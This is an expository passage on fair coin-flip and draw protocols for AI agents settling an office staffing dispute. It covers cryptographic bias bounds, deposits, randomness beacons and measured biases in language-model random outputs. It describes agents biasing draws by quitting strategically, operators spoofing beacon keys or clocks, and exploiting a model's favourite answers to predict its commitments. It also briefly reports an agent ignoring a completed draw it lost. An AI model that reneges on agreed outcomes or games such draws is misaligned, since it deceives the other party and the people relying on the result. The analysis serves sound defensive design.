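Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol can remove this bias entirely. In any protocol with *r* rounds, each consisting of one message in each direction, whose parties always agree when both are honest, one party can cheat to bias the other's output by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). If honest parties agree only with probability 1/2 + ε, the bound is ε/(4*r* + 1).

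The proof depends on what each agent would output if the other quit. Let *x*ᵢ be the bit Alice's agent would output if Carol's agent quit in round *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be the bit Carol's agent would output if Alice's agent quit just after sending its message in round *i*. Before any messages, the agents hold *x*₁ and *y*₀, which are independent, so if they are fair, they match only half the time. After the final round *r*, the agents hold *x*ᵣ₊₁ and *y*ᵣ, which always match. The probability of a match must therefore rise somewhere in between, and the agent whose bit is more up to date at that point can bias the other's output by choosing when to quit.

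Suppose Alice's agent wants a 0. In round *i*, it computes *x*ᵢ, which is its best indication of where the protocol is heading. If *x*ᵢ is 0, it sends one more message and then quits, which leaves Carol's agent with *y*ᵢ. If *x*ᵢ is 1, it quits immediately and leaves Carol's agent with the older bit *y*ᵢ₋₁. An attack that aims for 1 does the reverse. The biases that these two attacks achieve add up to

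P(*x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) − P(*x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ₋₁)

which is how much the agreement grows when Alice's agent sends its message. Two similar attacks by Carol's agent have biases that add up to the growth from its own message. Over all the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is 1 − P(*x*₁ = *y*₀). If *y*₀ is fair, this is 1/2. If *y*₀ isn't fair, Alice's agent can profit by quitting at the start, and including that attack brings the total back to at least 1/2. There are 4*r* + 1 attacks altogether, so at least one of them has a bias of (1/2)/(4*r* + 1), or 1/(8*r* + 2).

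Each attacker runs the honest software and only decides when to stop. This doesn't require breaking any cryptography, so a better hash function or a longer nonce doesn't help. Blum's protocol fits into two rounds, so the theorem gives it a minimum bias of 1/18, or about 5.6%. With 100 rounds, the minimum is about 0.12%.

The obvious way to use more rounds is to flip many coins and take the majority. In a version Cleve describes, if one party quits, the other fills in the missing flips with its own random bits. A cheater who quits can then undo only one flip after seeing its outcome, and that flip affects the majority only if the others are almost evenly split. The resulting bias is of order 1/√*r*, so halving it takes four times as many flips.

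### Hiding the round that counts

*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, gives a protocol whose bias shrinks with the number of rounds as fast as Cleve's theorem allows. Neither party can tell in which round it learns the result, so a party that wants to bias the result doesn't know when to quit.

In a simplified version, a trusted dealer secretly picks one of the *r* rounds at random and flips a fair coin to decide the result. In every round, the dealer sends each agent a bit. Before the secret round, these bits are independent of each other and unrelated to the result. From the secret round onwards, both agents receive the result. If one agent quits, the other outputs the last bit it received.

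Suppose Alice's agent receives its bit first in each round, wants a 1, and quits the first time it sees a 0. If it quits before the secret round, Carol's agent outputs a fair random bit, and Alice gains nothing. Quitting after the secret round also gains nothing, because Carol's agent already has the result. Alice's agent gains only by quitting in the secret round, when it has the real result and Carol's agent doesn't. It can't recognise that round, so its chance of quitting then is at most 1/*r*, and its gain if it does is at most 1/2. The bias is therefore at most 1/(2*r*), or 0.5% with 100 rounds. Quitting at the first 0 comes very close to this limit.

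The full protocol also randomises which agent learns the result first, roughly halving the bias to 1/(4*r*). This is still about twice Cleve's minimum, and Moran and colleagues leave open whether anyone can close that gap.

The agents can replace the dealer with a joint computation at the start. It splits every bit into two random-looking shares, one for each agent, and attaches tags that expose a forged share. In each round, the agents exchange shares, and each reconstructs one bit. If either agent quits during the setup, the other can safely flip a coin alone, because neither can learn anything about the result from its own shares.

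This setup relies on oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Hash functions alone probably aren't enough. Haitner and colleagues cite a proof by Maji and Wang that any protocol built only on an idealised hash function allows a bias of order 1/√*r*. Their own theorem shows that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds and a bias noticeably smaller than 1/√*r* would imply a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel, at least for infinitely many key lengths. Agents that want the optimal protocol therefore seem to need public-key cryptography, and they should consider the findings of late 2026 when choosing a method.

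Moran and colleagues also warn that general techniques for the joint computation often have a large overhead. A hundred rounds and a heavy setup would be hard to justify for a staffing dispute when a simple rule about quitting may be enough.

### Counting an abort as a loss

*Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two standards of fairness. In a strongly fair flip, no cheat can bias the result in either direction. Cleve proved this standard unattainable for two parties. In a weakly fair flip, a cheat can bias the result only against itself. Blum's protocol meets the weak standard with the added rule that an agent loses the draw if it leaves, misses the deadline or sends an invalid opening.

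This works for Alice and Carol because both want the review and both know it. Alice's agent gains nothing by leaving once it sees the result, since leaving would forfeit a win and wouldn't change a loss. Carol's agent would only forfeit by refusing to send *b*. Neither agent can win more than half the time, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the commitment.

Gradwohl and colleagues analyse the flip as a game in which the committing player opens the commitment if it has won and leaves if it has lost. They prove that neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by doing anything else. The result doesn't depend on empty threats, which a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

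Parties that exchange quantum messages can also run weak and strong flips, which can be secure even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. The bias of a weak quantum flip can be as close to zero as the parties like, but in the best strong ones a cheat can still force its preferred result with probability about 1/√2, or 71%. *Lower Bounds for Quantum Oblivious Transfer* (2010) uses this limit in its constructions.

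The forfeit rule fails if nobody else knows which result the leaver would dislike. For example, suppose Alice's agent holds two files, one of them faulty, and a coin decides which one Carol's agent inspects. Only Alice's agent knows which file is faulty. If Carol's agent must inspect the first file after an abort, and the fault is in the second, Alice's agent can leave whenever the coin picks the second file, and Carol's agent never finds the fault. Flipping a fresh coin after each abort is better, but it still cuts the chance of finding the fault from 1/2 to 1/4.

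Inspecting both files after an abort solves the problem, because inspecting both is at least as bad for Alice's agent as either result of the coin, wherever the fault is. The inspector doesn't need to know what the other side wants if the default after an abort is bad enough in every case. The drawback is extra work whenever an agent leaves for an innocent reason.

Parties asked for their preferences may have a reason to lie. Chung and colleagues describe a draw for larger groups in which one supporter of each result flips against the other, and a supporter who quits makes its whole side lose. Suppose Dan's agent publicly backs Carol but privately wants Alice to get the review. If the rules select it to flip for Carol, it can quit and make Alice win. Chung and colleagues prove that with three or more parties and private preferences, no protocol can stop every such attack, even under a modest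 standard that requires only that no group of cheats can make all its members better off.

*Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having an authority certify each party's preference and publish only the totals. For AI agents, the employer or operator would have to certify the agent's preference. That seems feasible for a bid with a stated price, but much less so for Alice's agent, whose preference comes from private messages about harassment.

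Weakly fair coin flips don't automatically combine into a fair draw with more than two outcomes, although strongly fair ones do, according to an abstract on the site of the cryptographers' association IACR (2024). Picking one of a thousand records, which takes about ten flips, may therefore need a forfeit rule for the whole draw instead of one for each flip.

### Deposits and other penalties

With a deposit, the agents don't need to know who wants which result. Each side puts up a sum in advance and loses it if it quits. Chung and colleagues mention several systems in which parties place deposits on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and lose them if they misbehave.

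The deposit has to exceed what Alice's side would gain by leaving. If winning is worth *V* to Alice's side and Carol's agent flips alone after an abort, leaving after a loss gives Alice's side a 50% chance of winning, so the deposit should be more than *V*/2, or $5,000 for a contract worth $10,000. If the default after an abort is Alice's preferred result, the deposit has to be more than *V*. Carol's agent therefore needs to know an upper limit on *V*, but not which result Alice prefers. That limit may be hard to set in the office dispute, since someone might give up a great deal to avoid working with a harasser.

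An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so a financial penalty falls on its operator. This is mostly an advantage, because the operator controls the software and may well be the one who decided to quit. The penalty could also be a loss of computing credits, priority on a shared machine or permission to bid for the next task. A penalty that affects only the instance, such as shutting it down, is much weaker because the operator can immediately start another copy.

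A bad reputation is a penalty only if it follows the agent, so the record would have to be attached to the operator or to a name that is hard to replace. The other agents also need to remember it. The coding agents that shared one machine honoured earlier deals only when they had memory from one task to the next.

Gradwohl and colleagues describe a penalty for quitting a coin flip that needs neither money nor a judge. Suppose two agents want to use the same server at noon. If both start, both jobs crash, which is worse for each than waiting. Once one agent is sure to start, the other does best to wait, so either order is stable. A coin flip can choose between the two orders, and if one agent quits the flip, the other takes the noon slot. The quitter then does best to wait, so no one has to enforce the penalty. This requires an activity after the flip in which the agents depend on each other,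 and a stable arrangement of that activity that is bad for the quitter. A one-off staffing decision may have no such activity or arrangement.

All these penalties can also hit an honest agent. Its service may go down, it may run out of room in its context, or someone may deliberately block its messages. Moran and colleagues cite an adversary who controls the communication channel as a reason to want strong fairness. If Dan's agent relayed the messages between Alice and Carol, it could make either of them forfeit by holding back one message. A public log of all messages and a reasonable deadline would reduce this risk, though the log wouldn't show whether an agent crashed or quit on purpose.

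Blum proposed that a judge, possibly a computer program, handle parties who quit. The parties sign their messages, and in a dispute the judge collects them and enforces completion of the protocol. For AI agents, an independent escrow service could play this role. Alice's agent would deposit its bit and nonce with the service before sending the commitment. The service would check that they match the commitment, wait for *b*, and open the commitment if Alice's agent went silent. It could not change the committed bit, but it could leak the bit to Carol's agent in time for a winning reply, so Alice would have to trust the service to keep the bit secret.

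Even a completed flip doesn't resolve the dispute if the loser ignores the result, as happened in one of the two office runs. An operator's deposit can cover this case too if the other side holds it in escrow until the loser starts the assigned task.

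## Public random numbers and draws among many parties

Alice and Carol could ask their colleagues' agents to join the draw, so neither has to rely on the other. Each of the five agents in the office picks a random 256-bit value, posts a commitment to it, and reveals the value once all the commitments are posted. The agents XOR the five values, hash the result, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of outcomes. As in the two-party flip, one honest agent is enough to make the result uniform if everyone reveals.

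### The last one to reveal

The agent that reveals last has seen the other four values, so it can compute the result before anyone else. If the group leaves out missing values, that agent can choose between two results, one with its value and one without. The chance that both results miss an outcome of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)², so the agent can get that outcome with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². Someone who controls the last two reveals can choose among four results by publishing both values, either one or neither, and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. For a coin flip, these chances of success are 75% and about 94%. For a one-in-ten outcome, they are 19% and about 34%. Adding honest agents doesn't lower these chances.

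Ethereum, a large blockchain, has this problem. Its validators, participants who lock up money as a stake, take turns adding blocks to the ledger. Each turn, or slot, lasts 12 seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch. A shared random value called RANDAO determines who gets which slot. In each slot, the validator signs the epoch's number, and the software hashes the signature and XORs the hash into RANDAO. Each key has only one valid signature for a given epoch, so the validator can't choose what it contributes. It can only add its block or skip its turn, and skipping leaves RANDAO unchanged. Someone who controls the last *k* slots of an epoch can therefore choose among 2ᵏ values.

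A validator with 20% of the stake gets 6.4 of the 32 slots on average. If it can pick the better of two random assignments, the average rises to about 7.7, and with four to choose from it rises to about 8.8. But it has to give up blocks to make this choice, and it holds the last slot in only one epoch in five. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) calculates that the best strategy raises its long-run share of slots from 20% to 20.68%. A validator with 5% of the stake can reach only 5.048%.

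These gains are small for Ethereum as a whole, but RANDAO is a poor way to settle a single dispute. Whoever holds the last slot before the draw can raise their chance of winning from 50% to 75% by skipping the slot, and giving up its block reward, when the result would be a loss. The documentation of future-drand, an unaudited open-source tool, implies that skipping a slot costs about $240. Skipping replaces a certain loss with a 50% chance of winning, so it is profitable whenever the win is worth more than about $480.

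In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) find that extra fines for skipping slots near the end of an epoch can make honest behaviour close to optimal again. But the fines have to exceed what cheating is worth, which is hard to estimate when one random value serves many purposes, as Bonneau (2025) points out in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*. Bonneau describes all group protocols of this kind as "essentially patches to the last revealer attack".

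### Letting the others finish

A threshold scheme lets a large enough part of the group, called a quorum, complete the draw without the absentees. The usual tool is Shamir's secret sharing, which picks a random line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret and gives each party a different point on it. For example, if the secret is 5, the line is 5 + 3*x*, and all values are remainders after division by 11, then the shares at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 0 and 3. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and find the secret. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits exactly one line through that party's point. With a curve of degree *t* − 1 instead of a line, it takes *t* shares to find the secret.

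In the office draw, each agent would hand out shares of its value when it commits. If it later refuses to reveal, any *t* agents can rebuild the value. In *RANDAO-based RNG*, Do, Tran and Le (2024) propose this for Ethereum and conclude that it prevents last-revealer attacks under favourable network conditions. The group has to trust that fewer than *t* members collude, since *t* of them could read the others' values before choosing their own. It also needs *t* members to stay online. Every agent sends a share to every other agent, so five agents send 20 messages and a hundred send 9,900.

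A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes random values at fixed times. In the beacon drand, the nodes jointly create one signing key and use it for every draw, instead of sharing a new secret each time. Each node holds only a share of the key. In each round, the nodes sign the round number with their shares, and any quorum of these partial signatures combines into the same full signature. The random value is the SHA-256 hash of the full signature. A node gains nothing by withholding its partial signature, because another node's would give the same result.

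In March 2025, Bonneau reported that drand had 20 nodes and a quorum of 11. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes a coalition of 15 independent organisations. The faster of drand's main networks, which drand (2023) calls quicknet, publishes a random value every three seconds. Anyone can use these values for free, so the agents need no setup of their own.

If ten of the 20 nodes go offline, the beacon stops. If eleven collude, they can compute every future value, although, according to drand's *Security Model*, they still can't change any. Nobody outside would notice, because the published values would be the same. Giving the nodes new shares would not end the problem, since the underlying key stays the same.

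The trust assumption also covers the software. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a bug, introduced in June 2024, that let one operator issue commands to the other operators' nodes. A rogue operator could have expelled the others step by step, lowered the quorum and recovered the whole key. A member of the coalition reported the bug in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg writes that an attack would have been immediately obvious and that nobody carried one out on any major installation.

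The cryptographic findings of late 2026 also raise doubts about drand. Its signatures use the elliptic curve BLS12-381, not P-384 or P-521. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA advisory is right, someone may be able to compute drand's secret key from its public key and predict every round's output without corrupting any node.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) gives the holder of a secret key exactly one output for each input, with a proof that anyone can check against the public key. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, name two well-known uses: the Algorand blockchain selects committees with VRFs, and the Chainlink service sells VRF outputs to programs on other blockchains. drand is in effect a VRF whose key is split among its nodes.

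A single key holder can't choose the output, but it sees the output first and can withhold one it doesn't like. Suppose Alice's agent publishes a VRF key and Carol's agent then picks the input. Carol's agent can't predict the output and Alice's can't alter it, so the key works as a reusable commitment in a two-party coin flip. Alice's agent must publish the key before it knows the input, because otherwise it could keep generating keys until one gave an output it wanted.

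### Making the result slow to compute

A delay function takes a set number of steps that nobody can run in parallel. A common method is to square a number, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeat many millions of times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't make it faster. A verifiable delay function also produces a short proof that lets anyone check the answer quickly.

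With such a function, the agents don't need commitments. They post their values openly within, say, one minute, combine them, and feed the result into the function, which takes ten minutes to compute. The last agent to post can see everyone else's values, but it can't find out in time which value of its own would win. If it posts nothing, the others continue without it, and it has to make that choice without knowing whether it helps.

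This works even if all but one of the participants are dishonest. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule it out, because its attacker has to know what result quitting would produce, and the delay hides this until it is too late. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, 2024) proves that every protocol that escapes Cleve's limit without an honest majority implies some form of delay function. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) proves that delay functions are also sufficient.

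With a verifiable delay function, the agents have to wait while at least one party does the computation. They also have to trust that nobody has a mathematical shortcut or hardware fast enough to finish the computation before the posting window closes. Bonneau describes these assumptions as relatively new, although the Chia blockchain has used a verifiable delay function since 2021.

### Shuffling the order

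*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) keeps ordinary reveals but makes it harder for a participant to arrange to reveal last. Each participant picks a secret *s*, hashes it to get H(*s*), and hashes that to get the commitment H(H(*s*)). In the first reveal phase, everyone publishes H(*s*), and the combined hashes determine a random order. The participants then reveal their secrets in that order, and the hash of all the secrets is the result.

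The last participant to reveal its secret can still cheat by withholding it. If one of *n* participants cheats, and a fresh coin decides whenever it withholds its secret, its chance of winning a coin flip is 1/2 + 1/(4*n*), or 52.5% with ten participants and 62.5% with two. A cheat could also refuse to publish H(*s*) after working out that the order is unfavourable, so the protocol needs deposits. Lee and Gee require a deposit and leave formal security proofs to future work. Their cheaper version, which runs mostly outside the blockchain, costs about $4.46 per draw for three participants.

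### What a beacon's certificate proves

NIST runs a beacon that is still labelled a beta version. According to NIST, it publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a number, a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value. The signature proves that whoever holds NIST's key issued the value, and the chain of hashes would expose a later change. Neither rules out that someone at NIST knew or chose the value beforehand. NIST's reference design has each publication commit to the random bits for the next one, so the beacon must already hold those bits. This commitment helps someone who combines two beacons, because it prevents NIST from choosing its bits after seeing the other beacon's output.

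A valid drand signature proves that the value is the only possible one for that round, but it doesn't rule out that a quorum colluded to learn the value in advance.

Quantum physics can provide evidence that a value did not exist beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a beacon at the University of Colorado that gets its randomness from a Bell test at NIST. Two stations about 110 metres apart each measure one photon of an entangled pair. Each station picks its measurement at random and records the outcome before light could carry information about the other station's choice to it.

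A simplified game shows why this certifies randomness. In each round, each station receives the question 0 or 1 and answers 0 or 1. The stations win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and match otherwise. If each station has a fixed answer to each question, and the answers match for the question pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), then all four answers must be the same. They therefore also match for (1,1), and the stations lose that round. With random questions, stations with fixed answers can thus win at most 75% of the time, whereas stations using entangled photons can win about 85%. A win rate reliably above 75% shows that the answers can't all have been settled in advance.

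The Colorado beacon collects 15 million trials in about a minute. Its software must certify at least 820 bits of min-entropy in the outcomes before it extracts 512 nearly uniform bits, with an error bound of 2⁻⁶⁴. The extraction needs an independent random seed, which comes from a drand round published after the beacon has committed to its data. Over the first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

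The certificate assumes that signals can't travel faster than light, that the random measurement choices are independent of the devices, that the timing and distance measurements are accurate, and that the recording equipment is honest and secure. Outsiders can use a linked set of hash chains to check the order of the steps, but they can't check whether the recorded data came from photons. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes Bell tests as giving assurance to the people who run the experiment. It adds that a quantum computer could in principle produce randomness that outsiders can certify too. For a staffing dispute, the extra assurance is hardly worth the wait, which is usually three to six minutes but about seven hours when the detectors' cooling system is being reset.

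### Drawing from a future round

Two agents can use drand as follows:

1. They write down the question, the outcomes in a fixed order, the rule that turns a value into an outcome, and what happens if the beacon fails.
2. They add the beacon's public key and the number of a round that is due several minutes later.
3. Both sign the text and post it in a shared log before that round is due.
4. They wait, fetch the round's value and check its signature.
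5. They hash the text together with the value and take the remainder after division by the number of outcomes. In the office, 0 gives Alice the review and 1 gives it to Carol.

Everything except the beacon value has to be fixed before that value is known, or an agent could influence the result by changing what is left open. In *Randomness Beacon Applications*, Brandão (2021) likewise calls for a precise, deterministic process around the random value. The parties have to fix the meaning of 0 and 1, as well as the exact text, including punctuation, that will be hashed with the beacon value. An agent that can still add a comma can try different wordings until the hash suits it. To hit one particular record out of a thousand, it needs about a thousand attempts, which take a computer a fraction of a second. If the text is fixed in time, hashing it ensures that two disputes using the same beacon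 round get unrelated results.

Naming the round late is just as bad, because the agent naming it can choose among values it has already seen. Quicknet publishes 20 values a minute, so if the agent can name any round from the past minute, the chance that all 20 coin flips go against it is only about one in a million.

This can also happen by accident. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, asked a public drand relay for the latest round 490 times. The answer was current in only 297 cases and at least five seconds old in 57. An agent that adds one to an outdated round number may name a round that is already public. It should instead calculate the number from the beacon's published schedule and leave a generous margin.

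The signatures must also be in the log before the round. Suppose Carol's agent signs in time but Alice's agent waits. Once the value is out, Alice's agent can sign if it has won and otherwise claim that it never agreed. The deadline makes it decide before it knows the result.

Checking and computing the result late, by contrast, is harmless, because the result will be the same a year later. But the agents must not switch to another round because a download failed or the beacon stalled, since a loser could invent such a failure to get a second draw. They also should not sign several versions of the text and later show Mary only one. In Karamuk and colleagues' scheme, independent servers enforce this by refusing a second text under a name already in use.

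If the agents distrust the beacon, they can add random values of their own. Ferreira and colleagues do something similar in a lottery, where the players reveal their values before a future block of the ledger supplies the last input. If a player doesn't reveal its value, the original commitment is used instead. If a drand round replaces the block, an agent can tell whether withholding its value would help only if it can predict the beacon. Even then, the draw is no worse than an ordinary coin flip in which one party reveals last.

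### When the operator controls the clock

An agent usually learns the time and receives the beacon value through systems that its operator controls. The operator can't forge a drand value for a public key that the agent already knows, but if it supplies both the key and the value, it can set up a fake beacon and know every result in advance. *A guide on how to use drand properly* (McClurg, 2023) therefore recommends checking the key through a separate channel.

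Time is harder to check. Suppose the real time is 10:30, but the operator has set the clock back to 10:00 and holds back all newer beacon values. The agent names the 10:05 round, thinking it is in the future, but the operator has known its value for 25 minutes. The signature will later pass every check. The agent can tell from a genuine beacon value that its publication time has passed, but not whether a later round has appeared. No other message can rule that out, because the operator can delay whatever comes in.

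The agent can instead ask for evidence that its text existed before the round. It sends the text to an independent server, which signs a receipt with the time of arrival. In the example, an honest server would date the receipt 10:30 or refuse the 10:05 round altogether. The operator can block the receipt but can't forge it if the agent knows the server's public key. Karamuk and colleagues have each text go to several servers run by different organisations. The order of events is then reliable as long as one of the required servers is honest and has a clock accurate to within a second. A signed reply from the other agent can also serve as evidence if that agent's operator is independent.

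The agent needs a tool to verify these signatures, and an operator that controls the tool can make it report success. The receipts are therefore most useful to Carol's agent, Mary or an outside auditor, who can check them later on their own machines.

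## What a language model produces when asked for a random value

An agent needs tools and some planning to draw from a beacon. If its instructions only say to pick something at random, it may just write an answer, as Dan's agent may have done when it posted "heads". How random that answer is depends on the probability the network gives each possible answer and on how the sampler draws from them.

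### A perfect sampler with lopsided odds

Suppose the network gives "heads" a probability of 0.85 and "tails" 0.15. The sampler takes a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "heads" if the number is below 0.85. Even if that number comes from the Colorado beacon, the sampler writes "heads" 85% of the time. Counting the results over many calls reveals this bias, but not a leaked seed, which makes even unbiased output predictable.

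A higher temperature evens out the odds, but often not by enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its two most likely answers when the prompt asked for particular odds. On some tasks the scores differed by more than 14, which makes the first answer over a million times as likely as the second. Turning a gap of 14 into 70/30 odds would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

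Most studies count a model's answers, which reflect both the network's probabilities and the effects of the sampler. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) instead calculated the probabilities directly for 18 families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each whole number in a range, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, an answer of "17" could also count as a "1".

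Ansari measures how far the result is from even odds with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. Nearly all of the unevenness comes from the network. Many samplers also discard the least likely tokens, but a common version of this rule added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

### How later training narrows the answers

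A base model is a network trained to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and each tuned version was further from a uniform distribution than its base model. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance from uniform for Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after tuning. When its reply began with "Answer: ", the tuned version picked 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), West and Potts had already found from sampled answers that base models come closer to uniform.

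The tuned models don't all favour the same number, but they almost never choose the first or last number of a range, and they rarely choose multiples of ten. Base models choose the ends less often than other numbers but don't avoid round numbers. A tuned model picking records from 1 to 100 would hardly ever inspect record 1, 50 or 100. People have similar habits. In street surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 said 7. Most of the tuned models also favoured 7 when choosing from 1 to 10.

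Jang and colleagues traced the change through OLMo-2, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Across five tasks with set odds, the base model's average distance from the target was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of extra tokens of training but no instruction tuning, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

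In another test, they took the weight changes made by tuning and added different fractions of them to a base model. The larger the fraction, the further the answers moved from the target, and at 125% the model did worse than at 100%. This is good evidence that tuning itself causes much of the problem, at least in the fairly small open models they tested. But base models can also be poor at random choice. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with tuned versions failed both tasks with five unevenly weighted options.

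### Favourite answers

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for uniformly random values, 200 times for each kind. The table shows its most common answers and the min-entropy implied by how often it gave them.

| Request | Favourite | Share of answers | Min-entropy | Min-entropy if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 0.36 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.04 bits | 3.32 bits |
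| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 1.09 bits | 4.70 bits |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 0.23 bits | 1 bit |

Forbidding a model's favourite number doesn't remove the bias. When the prompt added "Do not pick 42", GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other families of tuned models also had favourites between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models show the same pattern. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), Żatuchin asked six AI services in September 2026 for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so only about one in 700 sets of 200 fair draws would contain a repeat. GPT-5.6 Luna gave eight different tickets, and 101 of its 200 answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. Each service's most common ticket made up between 22.5% (Grok 4.5) and 68% (Perplexity's Sonar) of its answers. These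 shares correspond to about 2.2 and 0.6 bits of min-entropy, compared with 23.7 for a fair draw. Żatuchin couldn't rule out that some services stored an answer and sent it again, which would also produce repeats.

These figures combine four wordings of the request, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Grok 4.5's most common ticket made up 8% of its answers to one wording but 72% when the prompt asked for "lottery numbers". For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share ranged from 44% to 96%. So an opponent who knows the exact prompt can often guess better than you would expect from the combined figures.

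The language of the prompt also affects the bias. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having them simulate a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus went from 32% in English to 74% in Chinese. A fair coin gives between 36% and 64% heads in about 97% of runs of 50 flips, so of these four results, only GPT 5.1's in Chinese looks compatible with a fair coin. A developer who tests an agent's coin flips only in Chinese could miss a large bias in English.

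Zheng and colleagues report that most of the models came close to uniform when asked for a four-digit PIN, but 50 answers are too few to establish this for 10,000 possible PINs. A model that chose evenly among only 1,000 PINs would still produce 50 different ones more than a quarter of the time.

### Long lists and separate calls

In the largest test so far, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, including a weighted coin, an even spread between 0 and 1, and the bell curve. For each distribution, they asked each model for 1,000 values in a single response, and separately for one value in each of 1,000 calls. A model passed if a statistical test showed no significant difference, at the 1% level, between its values and the target distribution.

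With 1,000 values in one response, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution in 15, and the best model passed six. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed one.

With 1,000 values, a coin that is only about four percentage points off can fail the test, so failing doesn't necessarily mean a large bias. But many of the errors were large. In separate calls, 70% of the weighted coin's answers should have been 1, and seven of the 11 models missed that figure by about 30 points, roughly the same error as answering 1 every time.

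Models probably do better when they produce a list because they can adjust each value based on the earlier ones. After a run of heads, for example, they can write more tails. This improves the totals but makes the next value easier to guess. A list that alternates between heads and tails has the right frequencies, but anyone who has seen two entries can predict the rest. The tests that Zhao and colleagues used don't measure the order of the values, so passing them doesn't show that a list is unpredictable.

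Two agents in a dispute usually need a single value, so the separate calls are closer to their situation. But an agent in a real dispute generates its value after a long conversation, and the calls in these experiments had no earlier conversation.

The bias also appears when randomness is only a small part of the task. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and to place the correct answer evenly and at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at D in 5.5% of questions and at B in 46.8%, so a student who always guessed B would do almost twice as well as chance.

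### Recognising a model by its answers

Models' favourite answers differ enough to help identify the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected one-word answers from 165 models to ten requests, such as for a random number, colour or city, in four languages. For the median combination of model, request and language, the most common answer made up 71% of answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53.

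Bruckner uses these habits to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The checker compares the service's answers with a reference sample and accepts the claim if they are similar enough. With all 40 combinations of request and language, the equal error rate is 7.3%, meaning that the check can be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of false claims. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the rate is 10.6%.

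Identifying an unknown model is harder than checking a claim about which model it is. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models with requests like "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". The method records how often each of 94 models gives each answer, then picks the model whose record makes the new answers most likely. With forty answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. A short system prompt lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. *FLIPS* (2026) treats each combination of model and system prompt as a separate target. According to Parikh, it identifies 96% of 237 such combinations from the random binary sequences they write.

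An opponent can exploit this bias when an agent makes up its own random values. Suppose Alice's agent chooses the bit for its commitment by imagining a coin flip. Carol's agent can ask it a few dozen harmless questions to work out which model it runs on, then have a copy of that model flip the same coin a few hundred times to find out which side it favours. By betting on that side, Carol's agent can win most of the time without breaking the commitment. The copy's flips will be less accurate predictors if Alice's agent has a long private context that changes which side it favours.

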